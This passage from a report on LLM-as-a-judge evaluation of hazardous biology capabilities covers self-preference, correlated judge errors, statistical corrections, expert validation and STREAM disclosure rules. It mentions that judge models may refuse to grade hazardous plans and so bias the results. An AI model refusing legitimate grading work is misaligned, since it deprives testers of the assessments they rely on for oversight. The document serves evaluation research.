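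The tested model gets 20 of every 100 questions wrong. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the model's, the judge answers 16 of those 20 correctly. If the two have an error consistency of 0.5, it answers only 8 correctly.

A judge that has learned a different wrong answer from the tested model may still reject that model's mistake, although for a bad reason. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a measure that counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so a slight preference counts for less than a strong one.

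They then had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult exam questions in multiple-choice and free-text formats. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine open-weight judges marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to good judges, but the correlations were still 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

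In one case, Qwen2.5 72B ranked its smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, above the stronger Llama 3.1 70B. It marked 71% of the smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama's. On the multiple-choice questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%.

The judge also passed many wrong answers. If the smaller Qwen model was no more accurate in free text than in multiple choice, the judge passed at least 30 of the 59 wrong answers in every 100, so it caught fewer than half of the errors.

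Models' mistakes also seem to become more alike as the models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the increase. The models were all open-weight and none is recent, so the trend may not have continued. The study can't establish that similarity causes the higher grades, because nobody has found a way to make a model less similar to a judge without changing the model's abilities.

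In *JudgeBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer in 64.3% of the pairs written by GPT-4o, but in only 44.8% of the 270 pairs it had written itself. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 56.6% on its own pairs to 53.9% on Claude's. Some of Claude's drop is due to how the pairs were selected, since they came from questions that Claude answered inconsistently. A tester who uses a model to grade its own work faces the same problem, because the answers that most need checking are those to questions the model answers inconsistently.

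Using several judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. In the study of human-rights cases, three model judges agreed with one another far more than the human annotators did. The researchers warn against treating that consistency as evidence of accuracy, and against simply replacing human graders with a model judge.

### What missed errors do to the results

An invented example shows how a judge that rarely fails good work can still give a misleading result. A model writes 100 plausible plans, of which 20 would work. The judge passes 95% of the workable plans and catches 60% of the flawed ones:

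| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 workable plans | 19 | 1 |
| 80 flawed plans | 32 | 48 |

Of the 51 plans the judge passes, 19 (37%) work. A report based on the judge's grades would put the share of workable plans at 51%, more than twice the true figure. The judge passes so many flawed plans because they outnumber workable ones four to one. A 60% catch rate may be too high for subtle errors, since the best models missed many of the inserted errors on BioLP-Bench, although a judge can also fail a flawed plan for some other reason.

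For any share of workable plans p, this judge's pass rate is:

pass rate = 0.95 × p + 0.40 × (1 − p) = 0.40 + 0.55 × p

A model that never wrote a workable plan would still get a pass rate of 40%. If a new model wrote 30 workable plans instead of 20, the pass rate would rise by only 5.5 points. The judge makes weak models look dangerous and improvements look small. Testers who know both of the judge's rates can work back from 51% to 20%, but they need expert grades to estimate those rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops this kind of correction. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of expert grades required by more than half.

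The next table changes one thing at a time in the example:

| Judging arrangement | Workable plans passed | Flawed plans passed | Share of passed plans that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge that catches 60% of flawed plans | 19 | 32 | 37% |
| One judge that catches 90% | 19 | 8 | 70% |
| Three judges with independent mistakes, all of which must pass a plan | 17 | 5 | 77% |
| Three judges with identical mistakes, all of which must pass a plan | 19 | 32 | 37% |
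| One judge that catches 40% because the errors are subtler | 19 | 48 | 28% |

Three judges that each catch 60% of flawed plans will catch many more together if their mistakes are independent, though they will also fail two more workable plans. The extra judges add nothing if all three make identical mistakes. Real judges are presumably somewhere in between, and the trend that Goel and colleagues found would move them closer to making identical mistakes.

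The last row matters most when testers compare an old model with a new one. Suppose the new model also writes 20 workable plans out of 100, but its mistakes are subtler and the judge catches only 40% of its flawed plans. The pass rate rises from 51% to 67% even though the new model is no better at writing workable plans. Testers could easily mistake this rise for greater capability, especially if they measured the judge's catch rate on answers from a weak model, as RAND did with Mistral-7B.

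## How can experts' grades be used to check and correct a judge?

If experts grade a sample of the outputs that a judge has graded, testers can measure the judge's errors and remove most of their effect from an average score or a pass rate. The sample has to include outputs from the models under test, because error rates measured on weaker models can make the corrected result less accurate than the raw one.

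### Designing the validation study

A study that checks a judge against experts could go as follows:

1. The testers settle on the judge model, the rubric and the prompt, and don't change them afterwards.
2. They write down which statistic will decide whether the judge is good enough, and what value it must reach.
3. They draw outputs from every model they want to evaluate, including the strongest, and from every part of the judge's score range.
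4. They remove the model names and the judge's scores, and shuffle the outputs.
5. Several experts practise with the judge's rubric and then grade each output independently.
6. The testers compare the grades, keeping each expert's own scores so that they can also measure how well the experts agree.

The prompt has to stay fixed because small changes to it can shift the results a lot. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos, varying only the mix of accepted and rejected answers among the prompt's worked examples. When most examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate rose to 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus on one set of questions and 19.5 points above it on another. An equal skew towards rejection had no comparable effect. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over at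 least four random selections of them. The UK AI Security Institute's prompt also contains worked examples, but nobody has tested whether they skew grades on its partial-credit scale in the same way.

Choosing the statistic in advance matters because testers who choose after seeing the grades can usually find a number that flatters the judge.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* includes invented sample texts that suggest how much expert time grading takes. In one, three experts grade each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it, and spend an average of eight minutes on each question. In another, three biologists check a judge on a random 10% of its grades, or 192 answers. If each biologist spent eight minutes on each answer, the check would take about 77 hours of expert time.

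The experts in the first sample text also discuss their disagreements and drop the 7% of responses they can't agree on. Dropping them may be reasonable when the experts' grades are the final result, but in a study that checks a judge, it would remove some of the hardest cases and make the judge look better than it is.

### Correcting an average score

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 outputs an average score of 60. Experts grade a random 50 of them and score them 18 points lower than the judge did, on average. The corrected average is 60 − 18 = 42. If the standard deviation of the 50 differences is 16 points, the uncertainty in the correction is:

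standard error = 16 / √50 ≈ 2.3

95% interval = 42 ± 1.96 × 2.3 ≈ 38 to 46

The correction works for the average even if the judge's offset varies from one output to the next. FUSE's judge overrated harmless answers far more than dangerous ones, but a random sample contains both kinds in about the same proportions as the full set, so the sample's average offset can be used to correct the overall average.

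If testers deliberately sample across the score range, they have to weight each group's offset by that group's share of all the outputs. Suppose the judge scored 800 of 1,000 outputs below 70 and 200 above, and experts grade 25 from each group. On average, the judge scores 25 points higher than the experts in the lower group and 5 points higher in the upper group. The weighted offset is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 5 = 21 points. Subtracting the simple average of 15 instead would leave the corrected average 6 points too high.

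Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with other corrections. In words, the formula is:

corrected average = judge's average on all outputs − average of (judge's score − experts' score) on the double-graded outputs

The result is right on average however poor the judge is, as long as the outputs the experts grade are chosen at random, but a poor judge doesn't help much. If the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, their 50 grades alone would give an interval of ±5.5 points. Adding the judge's 1,000 grades narrows it to about ±4.6, assuming the judge's scores are equally spread out. If the standard deviation of the experts' scores were only 14 points, their grades alone would give ±3.9, and adding the judge's would widen the interval.

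A refined version, called PPI++, avoids that problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

corrected average = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the double-graded outputs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the simpler formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's scores. Testers choose the λ that gives the narrowest interval. This value is close to zero if the judge's scores correlate only weakly with the experts'.

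### Correcting a pass rate

The same idea works when the judge only passes or fails each plan, but there is also a correction based on the judge's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

corrected pass rate = (observed pass rate + catch rate − 1) / (share of workable plans passed + catch rate − 1)

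The catch rate is the share of flawed plans that the judge fails. In the earlier example of 100 plans, the judge passed 95% of the workable plans and caught 60% of the flawed ones, which gave a pass rate of 51%. The formula recovers the true share of workable plans:

(0.51 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.11 / 0.55 = 0.20

If the judge really catches only 50% of flawed plans, the same pass rate implies a very different result:

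(0.51 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.45 ≈ 0.02

A 10-point difference in the judge's catch rate changes the estimated share of workable plans from one in five to one in fifty. Forty flawed plans graded by experts are too few to detect that difference, because a catch rate of 24 out of 40 has a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 75%.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes flawed plans as often as workable ones. The formula divides any error in the numerator by J, so a J of 0.55 nearly doubles that error.

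The next table compares the methods when this judge grades 1,000 plans and experts also grade a random 50 of them. The figures are for a sample that reproduces the true rates, with 10 workable plans and 40 flawed ones.

| Method | Estimated share of workable plans | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 51% | 48% to 54% |
| Experts' 50 grades alone | 20% | 9% to 31% |
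| Prediction-powered inference | 20% | 6% to 34% |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 20% | 10% to 30% |
| Correction for error rates | 20% | 0% to 43% |

The raw pass rate has the narrowest interval and is the only wrong estimate. The best of the others barely improves on the experts' grades alone, so the judge's 1,000 grades add very little here. A judge that caught 90% of flawed plans would add more. With it, PPI++ would narrow the interval to about ±7 points, the same width that about 113 expert grades would give alone.

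Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference always gives a narrower interval than the error-rate correction. But the error-rate correction has an advantage when the share of workable plans changes. Suppose a new model writes 60% workable plans and the judge's error rates stay the same, so the judge passes 73%. Subtracting the old gap of 31 points, as prediction-powered inference does, gives 42%, while the error-rate formula gives the correct 60%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason.

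Lee and colleagues also estimate how many expert grades the method needs. For a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and catches 70% of incorrect ones, an interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 grades if the observed pass rate is 30%, four times the 50 that the Institute typically collects. They reduce the number by starting with about 10 correct and 10 incorrect answers, then collecting more of whichever type contributes most to the uncertainty. For hazardous plans, that would usually be the flawed ones, but testers can't pick those out until experts have graded them.

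### Why a correction may fail on stronger models

Testers can reuse old expert grades in the error-rate formula only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on every model. In the earlier example, the judge caught only 40% of a new model's flawed plans, so the pass rate rose from 51% to 67% although the share of workable plans was still 20%. Correcting with the old error rates gives an estimated workable share of (0.67 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 0.49. The correction therefore increases the false improvement from 16 percentage points to 29.

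Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure in real data. Two judges marked answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from an exam-style test with known answers. Gemma 3 was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. These are the estimates of its lead:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
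| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Error-rate correction shared by both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate error-rate correction for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Separate PPI++ for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3, the stronger model, than Qwen. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the other judge had 0.18 and 0.53. Correcting both models with the same error rates therefore widened Qwen's false lead, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model avoided that false certainty, but one of the resulting intervals ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead.

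Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing a correction between them. A large difference in J is a warning against sharing, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On maths questions, where the two models were almost tied, the difference in J was compatible with zero, yet Gemma 3 still came out significantly behind under the shared correction.

These were small models answering exam questions, so the size of the errors may not carry over to hazardous plans, but the mechanism should, because it follows from arithmetic. Whenever a stronger model appears, experts need to grade some of that model's outputs, as they typically do at the Institute.

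A correction could also account for known differences between groups of outputs. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a judge's verdicts for groups such as model families, which could help with self-preference. Its tests used pairwise comparisons, so it is unclear how well it would work on scores for single plans.

### When the judge refuses to grade

A judge trained to avoid dangerous topics may refuse to grade some hazardous plans, and it seems most likely to refuse the detailed or obviously dangerous ones. The plans it does grade would then not represent the full set, and a correction based only on those plans can't fix that.

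Suppose the judge refuses to grade 100 of 1,000 outputs, and the corrected average on the other 900 is 42. If experts would have given the refused outputs an average of 75, the true overall average is 0.9 × 42 + 0.1 × 75 = 45.3. Testers who have grades for only the 900 can say only that the overall average lies between 37.8, if every refused output deserves 0, and 47.8, if every one deserves 100.

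Refusals can have a larger effect on a pass rate. If 20 of 100 plans are workable and the judge refuses 10 plans, 8 of them workable, only 12 of the remaining 90 are workable. Even a perfect correction of the judge's grades on those 90 would give a pass rate of 13% instead of 20%. Counting refusals as fails would also understate the rate, at 12%.

There seem to be no published figures on how often judges refuse to grade hazardous plans. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) cites the nearest evidence, a fact-checking study in which judges often gave no verdict, especially on unfamiliar topics. So missing verdicts may not be random, even when the subject is harmless.

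The safest remedy is for experts to grade all the outputs the judge refused to grade, or a random sample if there are too many. Testers can then combine the results for the refused and graded outputs, weighting each group by its size. Another judge could grade the refused outputs more cheaply, but it would have its own offset, which experts would have to measure on those outputs.

### Does a panel of judges help?

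Averaging several judges' grades worked well for the break-in reports in SecRespond, but it can't remove mistakes that the judges share. If the judges are weak, their majority verdict may be unreliable.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) used three open models, with 27, 8 and 4 billion parameters, to judge, among other things, whether other open models had complied with harmful requests. All three judges gave the same label on only 22.4% of 275,966 items. Pairs of judges agreed on 36% to 54% of items.

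Going by those figures, two judges outvoted the third on about 71% of items, and all three gave different labels on about 6%. A fixed order of priority by model size settled the three-way splits. Agreement was higher on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended cyber and safety prompts, which are closer to hazardous plans.

Han and Takahashi tested a patch meant to make models safer, and for some groups of models, using a single judge's labels reversed the sign of the patch's measured effect. They used the majority label, which seems better than trusting one judge. But no human graded a sample, so the study can't show that the majority was right. The majority label looks wrong in some cases, such as responses labelled as refusals that opened by describing how to carry out an attack.

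A panel of frontier models would probably do better than these three. Testers should still validate the panel as a single judge, by comparing its final score with the experts' scores.

### Sending some outputs to experts

Testers can also use disagreement between judges, or between repeated runs of one judge, to decide which outputs to send to an expert. Deng and colleagues tried this by having Qwen 2.5 72B grade students' short answers to science questions ten times each. The system kept a grade only if enough of the runs agreed, and otherwise left the answer for a person.

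| | Correct or incorrect | Five categories |
|---|---|---|
| Loose rule: answers graded by the judge | 98.2% | 92.8% |
| Loose rule: accuracy on those answers | 77.4% | 59.3% |
| Strict rule: answers graded by the judge | 85.6% | 54% |
| Strict rule: accuracy on those answers | 81.1% | 64.1% |

With two labels, the method found answers worth checking. The judge was right on about 52% of the answers that the strict rule sent to a person and the loose rule didn't, which is little better than chance. If a person correctly graded every answer the strict rule sent them, overall accuracy would be about 84%.

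With five categories, the strict rule left almost half of the answers to people, and the judge graded about 64% of the rest correctly. Its accuracy on the extra deferred answers was not much lower, at about 53%, so agreement between its runs was a poor guide to accuracy in this case. Many rubrics for hazardous plans have more than five levels, though a frontier judge may be more consistent than a model from 2024.

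Repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time, as it did with the petunia protocols. Even under the strict rule, 19% of the two-label grades the system kept were wrong. Testers therefore need experts to check a random sample of the confident grades too. Corrections also have to be based on that sample, because the outputs that are difficult for a judge don't represent the rest.

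Testers can also send experts the outputs that score close to a threshold, but this saves little work if the judge is inaccurate. In the example of the 1,000 outputs, the differences between judge and experts had a standard deviation of 16 points. If those differences follow a normal curve, an output's corrected score has to be about 31 points from the threshold before a tester can be reasonably sure which side it belongs on. For a threshold of 60, experts would have to read every output with a corrected score between 29 and 91. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the range would be 50 to 70.

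If even one workable plan would cause concern, experts could instead read every plan that the judge passes. In the 100-plan example, they would read 51 plans and could remove all 32 false passes. They would miss the one workable plan that the judge failed, so this approach suits judges that rarely fail workable plans.

### What STREAM requires developers to disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has separate requirements for human graders and judges. A developer that discloses the minimum gets partial credit:

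| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | qualifications and institutional affiliation | their number and how the developer recruited them |
| Human grading process | the instructions and rubric in brief, and whether grading was blind | graders per item and how they settled disagreements |
| Agreement between human graders | whether it was high | a suitable statistic |
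| Judge model | the base model | any fine-tuning or other modification |
| Judge's grading process | the rubric and instructions in brief, and how the judge assessed answers | an example prompt, and whether and how the developer combined several runs |
| Validation of the judge | whether the developer compared it with experts, another judge or neither | an agreement statistic, and whether it covers all items or a subset |

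Developers may withhold sensitive details, such as parts of a rubric, if they share those details with an independent body that confirms this in the report.

The validation requirement is fairly easy to satisfy. A developer that did no validation can still get full credit by briefly explaining why. A developer that did validate its judge can report a single correlation, as in the standard's sample text, which gives a value of about 0.8. A single correlation could hide a large offset between the judge's grades and the experts'. If the developer pooled all its models, the correlation also wouldn't show whether the judge did worse on the strongest one.

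Even so, when STREAM appeared in August 2025, its criteria went beyond what developers were publishing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied them to three reports from that spring. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, and 8 of 22 for its long-form biology questions. Those counts cover all aspects of reporting, including how the developer tested the model. Version 1 of STREAM was still the latest in October 2025, though its creators plan to update it.

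Fiedler's checklist would fill some of the gaps. Fiedler asks evaluators to state whether a result is raw or corrected, which correction they used, and whether the expert grades behind it were for the same model's outputs. They should also report both of the judge's error rates and J, with confidence intervals, and the difference in J when they compare models. If J is low or differs clearly between models, Fiedler advises a weaker claim and warns against choosing the correction that gives the most favourable number.
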